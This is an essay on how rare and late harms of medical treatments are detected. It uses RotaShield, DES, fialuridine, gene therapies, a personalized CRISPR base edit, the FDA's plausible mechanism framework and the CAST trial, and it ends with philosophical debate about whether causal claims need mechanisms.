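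The same estimate implies about one extra case among the 10,054 vaccinated infants in the original trials, so several of the five cases recorded there may have been coincidences. Those five cases nevertheless led to intussusception being listed on the label and prompted officials to look for it in VAERS. If the trials had happened to record none, officials might have detected the problem later.

### An unexplained harm

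All this happened without anyone knowing how the vaccine made the bowel fold. Rotavirus infection can thicken the bowel wall and enlarge nearby lymph nodes, and the bowel might fold around a swollen node. But *Intussusception, Infection, and Immunization* (Kombo, Gerber and colleagues, 2001) describes two studies in which natural rotavirus infection did not appear to be a main cause of intussusception. Tissue from affected infants showed no significant clues. The cause may have been the rhesus monkey strain from which Wyeth had made the vaccine, or the large amount of virus in one dose. Utah Public Radio (2012) reported that scientists had never found the answer.

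Researchers can sometimes find a product's rare harms without understanding the product. They could measure RotaShield's, intussusception, without a theory of its cause because they knew what to count. An X-ray or ultrasound scan can confirm the condition, it is uncommon in young infants, and the extra cases came within days of a dose.

Not knowing why RotaShield caused intussusception became a bigger problem when other companies wanted to make rotavirus vaccines. Merck was already testing RotaTeq, a vaccine based on a cattle strain. In mice, the cattle strain had no effect on intussusception while a monkey strain increased it. Nobody knew whether this was relevant to human infants, so Merck had to count intussusception cases again, this time among infants given RotaTeq.

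### Trials designed to find one harm

Merck's trial enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Half received RotaTeq and half received a placebo. Staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose, and more than 99.9 per cent of the infants completed the safety follow-up. Whenever a committee confirmed a case of intussusception, an independent safety board learned which group the infant was in and decided whether to recommend continuing the trial.

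The board's stopping rule assumed that if RotaTeq were harmless, each case would be equally likely to fall in either group. The probability of six cases all falling in the vaccine group would then be (½)⁶, or 1.6 per cent, which is low enough to cross the stopping boundary. A second boundary covered the first week after a dose, when RotaShield had caused most of its harm. In simulations by Heyse and colleagues, the trial had a 6 per cent chance of stopping by mistake if the vaccine was harmless, and at least an 85 per cent chance of stopping if the vaccine had RotaShield's pattern of risk. The 85 per cent figure is better than the sample sizes above would suggest, partly because the board checked after every case and partly because the simulated risk was higher. A 37-fold increase over five days, at the background rate the planners assumed, comes to about one extra case in 4,000.

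The trial never reached a boundary. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases of intussusception within 42 days of a dose among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 given the placebo, a relative risk of 1.6 (confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4). The trial of GlaxoSmithKline's Rotarix, which uses a weakened human strain, included 63,225 infants and found six cases with the vaccine and seven with the placebo in the 31 days after a dose. The Sentinel Initiative, the FDA's safety monitoring programme, describes the trials as large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's, but their results do not strictly exclude one. The confidence interval for Rotarix ran from about 2.9 fewer cases per 10,000 infants than with the placebo to 2.2 more.

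### What surveillance found afterwards

Both vaccines turned out to carry a small risk. *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* estimates it at one to two extra cases per 100,000 infants, roughly a tenth to a fifth of RotaShield's. Merck's trial could not have shown this, because a risk of one in 100,000 would add only about a third of a case among 34,000 vaccinated infants. Combining trials did not help much either. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* pooled 25 trials, with 200,594 infants, and found 37 cases in each arm.

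Surveillance also missed RotaTeq's intussusception risk at first. A US study of 786,725 doses, 309,844 of them first doses, found no increase. A later study, *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants*, covered 507,874 first doses and found 1.1 extra cases per 100,000 infants (0.3 to 2.7). Its main analysis included only vaccinated infants and compared their risk soon after a dose with their own risk at other times. This removes the effect of any lasting differences between families who vaccinate and families who do not.

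The risk may also vary by place. MDedge's *No increased intussusception risk from rotavirus vaccine in Africa* describes a study that found no increase among African infants. The researchers suggested that the vaccine virus may multiply less in those infants, or that their diet, their earlier vaccination or the polio vaccine they received at the same time may matter. Without knowing the mechanism, they could not tell which of these was responsible or predict the risk in a country where nobody had measured it.

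According to CDC's 2004 account, surveillance worked for RotaShield because the harm was distinctive, came soon after vaccination, and affected about one infant in 10,000. The old oral polio vaccine paralysed about one person per million doses, and a harm that rare is much harder to study. Harms that begin slowly or long after vaccination are harder still. VAERS reports can prompt an investigation but cannot establish a cause, because the system has no comparison group and no count of vaccinated people who stayed well.

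Surveillance also starts only after people begin using the product. Kombo and colleagues describe 60 infants who developed intussusception within a week of taking RotaShield. Thirty-two had surgery, seven of the 60 lost part of their bowel, and one died. A larger trial would have exposed infants to the same danger, but fewer of them, and staff would have been watching for symptoms.

Even an accurate estimate of the risk did not settle whether to keep using the vaccine. If 90 per cent of the 3.8 million infants born in the US each year had received it, a risk of one in 10,000 would have meant about 340 extra cases of intussusception a year. Depending on the fatality rate, one to six of those infants would have died. RotaShield would probably have prevented more deaths than that, but it would have harmed infants who were healthy when they took it. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*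 acknowledged that the balance might be different in countries where rotavirus was deadlier. No other country had licensed RotaShield, and nobody used it after Wyeth withdrew it.

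## Diethylstilbestrol and fialuridine: harms that appeared late

RotaShield harmed infants within days of a dose, so a trial with enough infants would have found the harm. Extra participants do not help when a harm takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. Suppose that a drug eventually harms each user with probability *p*, and that a share *F* of those harms has appeared by the time the trial ends. The chance that a trial of *n* users sees at least one case is

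1 − (1 − *p* × *F*)ⁿ

If every case appears before the trial ends, *F* is 1 and the rule of three applies, so a trial needs about 3,000 users to be fairly sure of catching a harm that affects one in 1,000. If *F* is zero, the trial has no chance of catching the harm, however large *n* is. A drug that killed every user in the fifth year would look safe in a two-year trial of a million people. Between those extremes, researchers can make up for a short trial by enrolling more users, but this is expensive. If one case in a hundred appears before the trial ends, they need about 300,000 users instead of 3,000.

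### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s until the early 1970s to prevent miscarriage and other complications. Testing Treatments recounts that they believed a malfunctioning placenta caused these problems and that DES would improve it. Anecdotes seemed to support this. One British obstetrician prescribed DES to a woman who had had two stillborn babies, and her third was born alive. The obstetrician withheld it in her fourth pregnancy, and the baby died in the womb. One woman's pregnancies cannot show whether DES made the difference.

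Dieckmann and colleagues (1953), in *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?*, gave DES to 840 women and a placebo to 806. The drug did not reduce miscarriages or premature births. A reanalysis 25 years later, *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (1978), found that the published figures showed significantly more miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns among the treated women. These harms appeared early enough for the trial to record them, but the investigators, who were looking for a benefit, did not report them as harms. Many doctors kept prescribing DES even after the trial found no benefit. By one estimate, as many as 2 million pregnant women took it, a sizeable fraction of them after 1953.

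The late harm came to light in the late 1960s, when doctors in Boston saw several young women with adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that almost never occurs at that age. *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, 1971) matched each of eight patients with four healthy women born in the same hospital within a few days of her. In a case-control study like this one, researchers start with people who are already ill and look back for a cause. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the other 32 mothers had.

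Chance is a very poor explanation for this. In seven of the eight groups, exactly one mother out of five had taken the drug. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, she would have had a one in five chance of being the patient's mother, and the probability of this happening in all seven groups would be (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. Differences in memory would hardly produce a result of seven out of eight against none out of 32, although mothers of sick daughters may remember their medicines better than other mothers. The FDA advised doctors in 1971 to stop giving DES to pregnant women.

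Later research using a patient registry put the risk at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters, with an average age at diagnosis of 19. Many more of the daughters had abnormalities of the womb or cervix. The daughters' children are now adults, and follow-up studies suggest that the granddaughters have more irregular periods and more premature deliveries than other women, but nobody has established that they have more cancer.

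Dieckmann's trial could not have shown the cancer, however carefully it was run, because it studied pregnancies and the harm appeared in the children about 19 years later. Even if the investigators had traced every child, the 840 treated women would have had only about 420 daughters, and the chance of at least one case among them was about one in three. For a 95 per cent chance, the investigators would have had to follow about 3,000 exposed daughters, from about 6,000 treated mothers, until around 1975. Herbst and colleagues needed only eight patients because they started from the cancer, which was so rare in young women that even a few cases were suspicious. If DES had slightly raised the risk of a common illness at the age of 50, a study like theirs would probably have found nothing.

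Researchers did trace the children from one randomized trial. *A randomized double-blind controlled trial of the value of stilboestrol therapy* (1983) reports that family doctors had recorded psychiatric illness, mainly depression and anxiety, about twice as often among the sons and daughters of treated women as among those of women in the control group. The investigators had not expected this and argue that neither bias nor chance is likely to explain it. Because treatment had been assigned at random, the two groups could still be compared fairly decades after the trial began. However, an unexpected result among many outcomes needs confirmation, and a second such trial would take another generation.

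### Fialuridine

Fialuridine's harms appeared after weeks rather than decades, but its early trials were also too short to detect them. The drug resembles thymidine, one of the building blocks of DNA, and researchers hoped it would stop the hepatitis B virus from copying itself. Trials lasting two to four weeks had shown that it suppressed the virus, and in 1993 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a longer one. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) describes an open-label study (everyone knew who was taking what) of two dose levels, with treatment planned to last six months.

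Doctors examined the 15 patients and tested their blood every week or two. McKenzie, Fried and colleagues (1995), in *Hepatic Failure and Lactic Acidosis Due to Fialuridine (FIAU)*, report that in the thirteenth week one patient suddenly developed liver failure and lactic acidosis, the same build-up of lactate that phenformin had caused. The investigators immediately stopped the drug for everyone, but patients kept getting worse. Seven had severe liver damage, of whom five died and two survived after liver transplants.

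Nearly half the patients suffered severe harm, yet a four-week trial with a thousand times as many patients could have ended before anyone's liver failed.

An earlier case had given warning, but nobody could recognize it at the time. The National Academies' review describes a man who arrived at NIH in December 1992, four months after he had finished a course of fialuridine. His abdomen was full of fluid, his nerves were damaged, and he had signs of pancreatitis and unexplained lactic acidosis. Doctors attributed the fluid to complications of gall bladder surgery. In hindsight, his symptoms closely match those of the patients in the 1993 trial. But he was only one patient, his symptoms had several possible explanations, and nobody yet had a theory that connected the problems in his nerves, pancreas and blood to the drug.

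The 1993 trial also had no untreated group, which made it harder to tell liver damage caused by the drug from damage caused by hepatitis B itself. Morton Swartz, who chaired the review, told BioWorld that trials of extended treatment should always have a control arm and that investigators should analyse their data as it comes in. Both measures would help investigators recognize a harm sooner, but the harm would still take as long to appear.

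### Why the animal tests looked clean

Fialuridine had passed tests in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys before the fatal trial, with no sign that it would destroy the human liver. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that the patients' illness probably came from widespread damage to mitochondria, which have their own DNA. Similar drugs for HIV, such as zidovudine (AZT), tend to end a DNA strand when a cell builds them into it, but fialuridine has a chemical group that allows the strand to continue past it. The faulty DNA may have produced faulty mitochondria. This would explain why the harm appeared late, since a cell can run on its existing supplies for some time, and why patients kept getting worse after treatment stopped, since the drug was already in the DNA.

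The difference between species took longer to explain. In the 2000s researchers found that the membranes of human mitochondria contain a transporter protein, hENT1, that carries fialuridine inside. Mice have a version of this transporter on the surface of their cells, but it lacks a short sequence that directs it to the mitochondria. A mouse could therefore take large doses of fialuridine while very little reached its mitochondria.

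Knowing about the transporter might not have prevented the deaths. It would have given investigators a reason to distrust the mouse results and to test the drug for many weeks on human cells while measuring lactate. But knowing that a drug enters the mitochondria does not show how much damage it will do there. AZT and its relatives also injure mitochondria in some patients, usually more mildly, and doctors prescribe them because the benefit is large. An investigator could not have predicted from the transporter's structure that a dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram would cause liver failure in week 13. In any case, nobody in 1993 could have used this knowledge, because the discovery came more than ten years later.

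Better animal experiments might have revealed the danger even without this knowledge. After the trial, researchers gave fialuridine to woodchucks, a standard model for hepatitis B because they carry a similar virus. The animals seemed well after four weeks, began to lose weight after six to eight, and were dead or dying within about four months. Because woodchucks are rodents, the result also suggests that the transporter does not fully explain which species are at risk.

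In 2014 a team led by Gary Peltz at Stanford University reported on mice whose livers consisted largely of human cells. Within two weeks fialuridine caused liver damage and lactic acidosis much like the patients', at doses as low as about ten times the human dose, while ordinary mice stayed healthy. Sofosbuvir, a related drug that hepatitis C patients take safely, caused no such damage. An investigator could have run this test without knowing about the transporter, on the general principle that human liver cells are a better guide to human livers than mouse cells are. This is a serious point in favour of testing, but the team already knew which organ to replace and which drug to try, and a mouse with a human liver would not reveal a poison that acts on the human heart.

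### Using a mechanism to decide how long to look

Gene therapy shows what a tester can do when the mechanism of a late harm is already known. Some gene therapies use a modified virus, called a vector, to insert a working gene into the patient's DNA at places nobody chooses. If the inserted DNA lands beside a gene that controls cell growth, it can switch that gene on, and the cell may multiply and eventually become cancerous. Doctors learned this in the early 2000s, when six patients treated for a severe immune deficiency developed leukaemia, as *Gene therapy for the leukodystrophies* recounts.

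The FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020) uses this knowledge to recommend how long to follow patients. The recommendation depends on whether a product edits the genome, persists in the body, inserts itself into DNA, or can lie dormant and reactivate. A product that does none of these things may need no long-term follow-up. For vectors that insert themselves into DNA, the FDA recommends 15 years of follow-up, with scheduled visits for at least the first five years and yearly contact after that. For adeno-associated virus (AAV), a vector that mostly stays outside the chromosomes, it recommends up to five years.

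Skysona, a treatment for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, shows why a long schedule is necessary. This inherited disease destroys the brain's white matter in young boys. Doctors remove the boy's blood stem cells, use a vector to insert a working gene, and return the cells to his body. *Gene and Cellular Therapies for Leukodystrophies* reports that laboratory and animal tests had not identified cancer from inserted genes as a measurable hazard. *Retroviral gene therapy in Germany with a view on previous experience* describes an interim report on 17 boys that found no sign of it after a median of 29.4 months. When the FDA approved Skysona in September 2022, three of the 67 boys in the trials had developed a blood cancer. Duncan, Bledsoe and colleagues (2024), in *Hematologic Cancer after Gene Therapy for Cerebral Adrenoleukodystrophy*, counted seven and gave the time of each diagnosis, so we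 can see what shorter trials would have found.

| Time since treatment | Diagnoses so far, among the seven |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 |
| 2 years | 1 |
| 3 years | 4 |
| 5 years | 6 |
| 8 years | 7 |

By July 2025 the FDA had received reports of ten cases among the 67 boys (15 per cent), diagnosed between 14 months and ten years after treatment (FDA, 2025). With so few boys, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 25 per cent, and more cases may follow.

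Knowing the mechanism also made each case more informative. There was no randomly assigned comparison group, but Duncan and colleagues could read the DNA of the cancer cells. In all six patients with available data, the dominant family of cells carried the vector at one of two genes known to promote blood cancer. This is much stronger evidence that the treatment caused the cancer than timing alone, the only evidence doctors had for the first infants with intussusception after RotaShield. Knowing the mechanism also helps doctors look for warning signs before a boy falls ill. Each treated cell carries its insertion at a particular place and passes it on, so a blood test can show whether the descendants of one cell are taking over. The FDA wants this test done at least twice in the first year and annually thereafter.

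People can know how a treatment might cause harm and still misjudge how often it will. Zolgensma, which treats a muscle-wasting disease in infants, uses a virus called AAV as a vector to deliver a gene. In November 2026 its manufacturer, Novartis, disclosed tumours in nine patients. Cathomen (2026), in *Novartis meldet Tumorfälle nach Gentherapie Zolgensma*, points out that researchers had described tumours in mice after AAV gene therapy in 2001, 18 years before Zolgensma reached the market. Gardner (2026), in *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma*, notes that the product's label mentioned that the virus could insert itself into DNA, but as a theoretical risk. In two of the nine patients, the tumour contained vector DNA in or just before GLI1, a gene that can drive cancer.

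Nobody can yet calculate the risk from these nine cases. More than 6,000 patients have received Zolgensma, the time since treatment varies, and Cathomen cautions that some of the tumours may have had other causes. The mouse studies correctly identified the danger, unlike those of fialuridine, but could not show how often tumours would occur in children. If such tumours can take many years to develop, five years of follow-up will be too short.

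Newsroom America's *FDA Investigating Serious Risk of Malignancy Linked to Zolgensma Gene Therapy* (2026) reports that the FDA extended its Zolgensma warning to Itvisma, a product for older patients that contains the same vector and gene, although nobody had reported a tumour after Itvisma. Merck could not judge RotaTeq's risk from its components in this way, because nobody knew which part of RotaShield had caused its harm.

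### Whether waiting could replace understanding

A sceptic could reply that regulators can learn about late harms by counting them, without knowing the mechanism. Regulators could make every developer follow users for 30 years, or release each new product to a few people at a time.

Slow release would have worked well for DES. Two million mothers took it over about 25 years, which is 80,000 a year, or roughly 40,000 exposed daughters. About 3,000 daughters must be exposed to be fairly sure that one will develop the cancer, which then takes about 19 years to appear. At the actual pace, the first 3,000 were born within a month, but about 760,000 were exposed within 19 years, enough for some 760 cancers. If regulators had limited use to 1,000 exposed daughters a year, the warning would have come after 22 years, three years later than at the actual pace. By then 22,000 daughters would have been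 exposed, and about 22 would be expected to develop the cancer. When a harm takes a long time to appear, rapid release reveals it only slightly sooner and exposes far more people.

Waiting for late harms to appear hurts patients who would have benefited from the treatment. DES did not work, so a woman who went without it lost nothing. But boys with untreated cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy usually die less than five years after their symptoms begin, according to *Gene Therapy for Inherited Metabolic Diseases*. The latest known cancer after Skysona appeared ten years after treatment. A regulator who insisted on ten years of follow-up without cancer would have withheld Skysona for more than twice as long as untreated boys usually live once symptoms begin. A stem-cell transplant from a matched donor can also halt the disease, so the FDA has instead restricted Skysona to boys who have no such donor.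 For them, a 15 per cent risk of blood cancer may well be worth taking.

Waiting also requires researchers to look in the right place. If they had followed only the mothers who took DES, even for 30 years, they would have missed the cancer in the daughters. Researchers who don't know the mechanism have no reason to stop at any particular time, since 20 years without harm don't rule out a harm that takes 25 years to appear. The FDA can excuse some gene therapies from follow-up because tests show that the vector has left the body, but that reasoning depends on knowing that the vector must persist to cause late harm.

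Even with a theory, long follow-up is a burden. RAPS's *Refine gene therapy follow up guidance expert says* reports that Anne-Virginie Eggimann, a regulatory specialist at bluebird bio, which developed Skysona, wanted regulators to refine their recommendations for gene therapy follow-up. Skysona turned out to be a strong reason to keep the long schedule. Patients who have received it now need a blood count at least every three months, and the FDA advises doctors to monitor them for cancer for life.

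## Gene editing for single patients: approval that rests on a known mechanism

Skysona's trials included 67 boys, too few to estimate the risk of cancer precisely. KJ Muldoon's treatment had one patient, because his doctors designed it for his particular mutation. A randomized trial was impossible, so the decision to treat him depended on knowing what was wrong in his cells and what the treatment would change.

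KJ was born in August 2024 with severe carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 (CPS1) deficiency, which affects roughly one newborn in 1.3 million. Breaking down protein produces ammonia, which the liver normally turns into harmless urea. The CPS1 enzyme carries out the first step of this conversion. Without it, ammonia builds up within days of birth and can cause brain damage, coma or death. Musunuru and colleagues, who treated KJ and described the case in *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (2025), estimate that half of affected babies die in early infancy. Doctors restrict protein and give drugs that remove nitrogen, but Penn Medicine says the usual treatment is a liver transplant.

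### The edit and the doses

KJ had inherited a faulty copy of the CPS1 gene from each parent. In one copy, a single wrong DNA letter, a T in place of a C, made the cell stop building the enzyme after 334 of its 1,500 amino acids. The other copy also contained a premature stop signal. His parents were healthy with one faulty copy and one working copy each, so his doctors had good reason to think that correcting one copy in enough liver cells would help.

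KJ's treatment used an adenine base editor, a protein that changes the DNA letter A to G. A on one strand of DNA pairs with T on the other, and G pairs with C. The editor changed the A opposite KJ's wrong T into a G, and the cell then replaced the T with a C to match. A guide RNA, a short molecule whose 20-letter sequence matches the target, brought the editor to the right place. This targeting method comes from CRISPR, a bacterial defence system.

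The team packed the guide and the instructions for making the editor into fatty particles that liver cells absorb. The cells destroy both within days, but the corrected letter remains. The team spent about six months developing the treatment, including tests in mice with KJ's mutation, in monkeys and in human cells. The FDA took a week to permit its use in one child, but did not approve it for sale.

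KJ spent his first months on a very restrictive diet at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where he received the first dose in February 2025, according to the hospital's *World's First Patient Treated with Personalized CRISPR Gene Editing Therapy*. That dose was a cautious 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. He received 0.3 milligrams per kilogram about three weeks later and a third dose in April.

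### What the doctors could measure

In the seven weeks after the first dose, KJ's doctors were able to give him more protein and halve his nitrogen-removing medicine. He also recovered from viral infections, which are dangerous in this disease because illness makes the body break down its own protein. Musunuru and colleagues recorded no serious adverse events. KJ went home in June. His weight was at the ninth percentile for his age before treatment, and The Pennsylvania Gazette's *CRISPR's First Custom Cure* reports that it later reached the fortieth.

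Nobody knows how many of his liver cells carry the correction, because finding out would have required a liver biopsy, which the team considered too risky for him. A team member told The Pennsylvania Gazette that "everything has to be inferred".

The inference that the edit helped KJ is reasonable but not certain. His survival is weak evidence, because about half of affected babies survive infancy and he had already reached seven months before the first dose. The changes in his diet and medicine are better evidence, although his doctors chose both and knew that he had been treated. The mechanism provides the strongest argument, because a child with a stop signal in both copies of the gene has no known way to start making the enzyme unaided. A lasting improvement in how he handles protein is therefore hard to explain without the edit. It is much harder to say how large the benefit is, how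 long it will last, or whether the editor changed anything else. KJ will need monitoring for the rest of his life.

### The plausible mechanism framework

The FDA has since proposed a way for manufacturers to win approval for treatments like KJ's. Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then two of its leaders, described this "plausible mechanism pathway" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 12 November 2025 (King & Spalding, *FDA Leaders Propose New “Plausible Mechanism Pathway”*, 2025). They used KJ's case as their example (AABB, *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies*, 2025). Patient advocates welcomed the idea, but BioCentury's *Makary’s plausible mechanism pathway praised as positive step, criticized for vagueness* (2025) reports complaints that it lacked detail.

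FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft guidance issued on 23 February, supplied much of the detail. It mainly covers gene editing and drugs that act on RNA, for severe diseases with so few patients that a randomized trial is usually not feasible. A manufacturer has to explain why it cannot run one. The framework has five elements, which KJ's case meets to different degrees.

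| What the FDA looks for | KJ's case |
|---|---|
| A specific abnormality with a clear connection to the disease | A stop signal in both copies of the CPS1 gene |
| A therapy aimed at the underlying cause or a step close to it | An editor that removes one of the stop signals |
| A well-characterized course of the disease in untreated patients | Ammonia rises within days of birth, and about half die in infancy |
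| Confirmation that the therapy edited or acted on its target | Shown in cells and mice, but not measured in KJ's liver |
| Improvement in clinical outcomes or in the course of the disease | More protein and half the medicine within seven weeks |

Under the unchanged legal standard, a manufacturer still needs "substantial evidence" that the treatment works and enough information to conclude that it is safe. The FDA expects to accept one well-controlled investigation with confirmatory evidence, as the law already allowed. The framework gives the mechanism a larger role, because laboratory data showing that an editor corrects the mutation can count as confirmatory evidence. The first study in humans may also be the main evidence for approval.

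Mark Witcher, in *Does The FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway Revolutionize The Way All Risks Are Analyzed?*, describes the FDA's draft guidance as the first regulatory guidance to make mechanism, rather than data, the primary source for analysing risk. This slightly overstates the change, because the FDA still wants to see patients improve. The guidance will not bind the FDA or anyone else even when it is final, according to the Federal Register's *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026).

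### What replaces the control group

With no comparison group, researchers have to estimate what would have happened to the patient without treatment. They can use records of untreated patients (the disease's "natural history") and the patient's own condition before treatment. The FDA recommends collecting measurements as soon as the patient is identified, while the treatment is still in development. Researchers should also decide in advance which outcomes to measure and how to analyze them, as in a trial.

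The comparison is more convincing when the disease is more predictable. If at most one untreated patient in 20 would improve as much as the treated patient did, the chance of seeing that improvement without an effective treatment is at most 5 per cent. For three patients in a row, the chance is at most (1/20)³, or one in 8,000. This calculation assumes that the treated patients resemble those in the records. If the records are 20 years old and intensive care has improved since then, today's patients may do better for that reason alone. Random assignment would have removed this problem.

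For this reason, the FDA accepts a simple before-and-after comparison mainly when the effect is dramatic, appears soon after treatment and is unlikely to happen spontaneously. The manufacturer will probably need much better natural history data if the disease progresses slowly, and longer follow-up if it comes and goes. In every case, the manufacturer must show that other treatments or ordinary variation cannot reasonably explain the improvement.

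### Looking for edits in the wrong place

Observing a handful of patients reveals almost nothing about uncommon harms. If *n* patients are all unharmed, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the risk is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the exact form of the rule of three for small numbers. The bound is 95 per cent for one patient, 45 per cent for five and 26 per cent for ten.

Knowing how the editor works allows a different kind of check. A guide RNA brings the editor to places that closely match its 20 letters and lie beside a short motif, which for KJ's editor has two fixed letters. A computer can list such places. There are 32,551 sequences that differ from a given 20-letter guide in three letters or fewer, and about 6.2 billion starting points on the two strands of the human genome. If the genome were random, the expected number of near matches beside the motif would be

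6.2 billion × 32,551 ÷ 4²⁰ ÷ 16 ≈ 11.5

Real genomes are not random, and the true number varies greatly between guides. But researchers can treat human liver cells with the editor and read the DNA at each listed place, which reduces part of an open-ended safety question to a finite set of checks.

The FDA wants these studies done in human cells of the target type and in other cell types that the product may reach. The studies should check for edits elsewhere in the genome, unintended changes at the target, and damage to whole chromosomes, using sequencing that can detect rare events. The FDA issued a further draft guidance on 14 April 2026. Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Safety Testing for Gene Editing Therapies* (2026) describes how this draft also covers human genetic variation, which matters because one person's DNA may contain a near match to the target sequence that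 the reference genome lacks.

A list based on the mechanism can miss changes that the theory behind it does not predict. Zuo and colleagues, in *Cytosine Base Editor Generates Substantial Off-Target Single-Nucleotide Variants in Mouse Embryos* (2019), treated one cell of a two-cell mouse embryo and later compared its descendants with those of the untreated cell, much as a trial compares patients. The comparison showed that a cytosine base editor, a relative of the one KJ received, had caused more than 20 times the normal number of single-letter changes, mostly at places not predicted from the guide sequence. Adenine editors caused no such increase.

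The FDA accepts that little safety information will exist when it approves these products. It will probably require manufacturers to keep collecting data afterwards, and it may require long-term follow-up like that it recommends for other gene therapies. KJ's editor did not persist in his cells, which removes one source of late harm, but any unwanted edit would be as permanent as the intended one.

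### A convincing mechanism that was wrong

Cardiologists in the 1980s also had a plausible mechanism. People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Such deaths usually occur when the ventricles' rhythm breaks down completely. Cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would save lives. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats very well, and many doctors prescribed the drugs for this purpose.

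The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), funded by the US government, began enrolling patients in June 1987. Each patient first tried the drugs, and the investigators randomized only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They assigned 432 patients to encainide, 323 to flecainide and 743 to matching placebos. In April 1989 they stopped both drugs early because too many of the treated patients were dying. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports the deaths over an average of ten months.

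| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference of 4.8 percentage points means about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the investigators stopped testing that too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with three of 660 who did not take it. Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* (1995) estimates that drugs of this type killed tens of thousands of Americans before doctors stopped using them in this way.

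The most likely explanation is that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart. In muscle that a heart attack has scarred or starved of oxygen, a slowed signal can circle back and set off the fatal rhythm the drugs were supposed to prevent. The extra beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death.

The drugs in CAST had acted on their target in every patient who entered the main trial, so confirming that a treatment hits its target does not show that it helps. Two of the FDA's other requirements offer some protection. Manufacturers must provide evidence that the mutation helps cause the disease, which is usually easier for a broken gene than it was for extra heartbeats, and patients must normally improve clinically. The protection is weaker under accelerated approval, which lets a manufacturer rely on a laboratory measure that is only "reasonably likely"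 to predict a benefit. The FDA generally intends to grant such approval only once a study to confirm the benefit is under way.

CAST also shows how much a small study without a control group can miss. At the death rates above, an average of 0.8 out of ten patients taking the drugs would die within ten months, compared with 0.35 out of ten taking a placebo. Their doctors would have seen nothing unusual, since some people die after heart attacks whatever they take.

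### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Philosophers disagree about how much a mechanism should count. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally need evidence both that the cause changes how often the effect occurs and that a mechanism connects them. This is now known as the Russo-Williamson thesis. A correlation alone could be due to a hidden third factor, and a real mechanism could have no overall effect because another mechanism cancels it.

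Ignaz Semmelweis is one of their examples. In 1846, about 11 per cent of the mothers in one maternity ward of his Vienna hospital died, compared with under 3 per cent in another. He had doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution from 1847, and by 1848 the death rate in the worse ward had fallen to about 1 per cent. Many physicians still rejected his explanation, that doctors carried "cadaverous particles" from dissections to their patients, and were persuaded only after germ theory supplied a mechanism. The case fits the thesis as a description of how doctors behave, but makes it less attractive as advice, because women died while the profession waited for a mechanism.

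Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, gives trials much more weight. In *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011), he points to treatments that doctors rightly accepted before anyone could explain them, and others with good explanations that turned out to be useless or harmful, including the drugs in CAST. He would still let mechanistic reasoning count when researchers know most of the chain from treatment to outcome and have allowed for other effects along the way. The theory behind the CAST drugs does not meet that standard because nobody had shown that removing the extra beats would prevent the deaths.

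Defenders of the thesis can reply that CAST is not a counterexample. Before the trial, doctors had a mechanism but no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths, so under the thesis they should have waited. Phyllis Illari adds in *Mechanistic Evidence* (2011) that researchers need evidence that some mechanism exists, but not necessarily a full description of it, and that one study can supply both kinds of evidence.

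The thesis is easier to defend if it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, but it then adds less to the results of good trials. A large randomized trial rules out most hidden third factors, so its result is evidence that some mechanism connects the drug to the outcome. If the thesis required researchers to know the details of the mechanism, metformin's effect on glucose and RotaShield's effect on the bowel would both be counterexamples. The thesis is most useful when the evidence that a treatment made a difference is weak, as in KJ's case, where neither his improvement nor the genetics would be convincing without the other.

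Alex John London extends the case for testing to medical software in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Critics had objected to diagnostic programs that are accurate but whose reasoning nobody can follow. London answers that medicine has long relied on treatments that worked although nobody could explain how, such as aspirin and lithium, and that its theories are often too incomplete to trust. He argues that in such cases it matters more to show that a tool is accurate than to explain how it works. Metformin and CAST both support him, since doctors could rely on metformin without understanding it, and CAST showed that they had been wrong to rely on a theory they found convincing.

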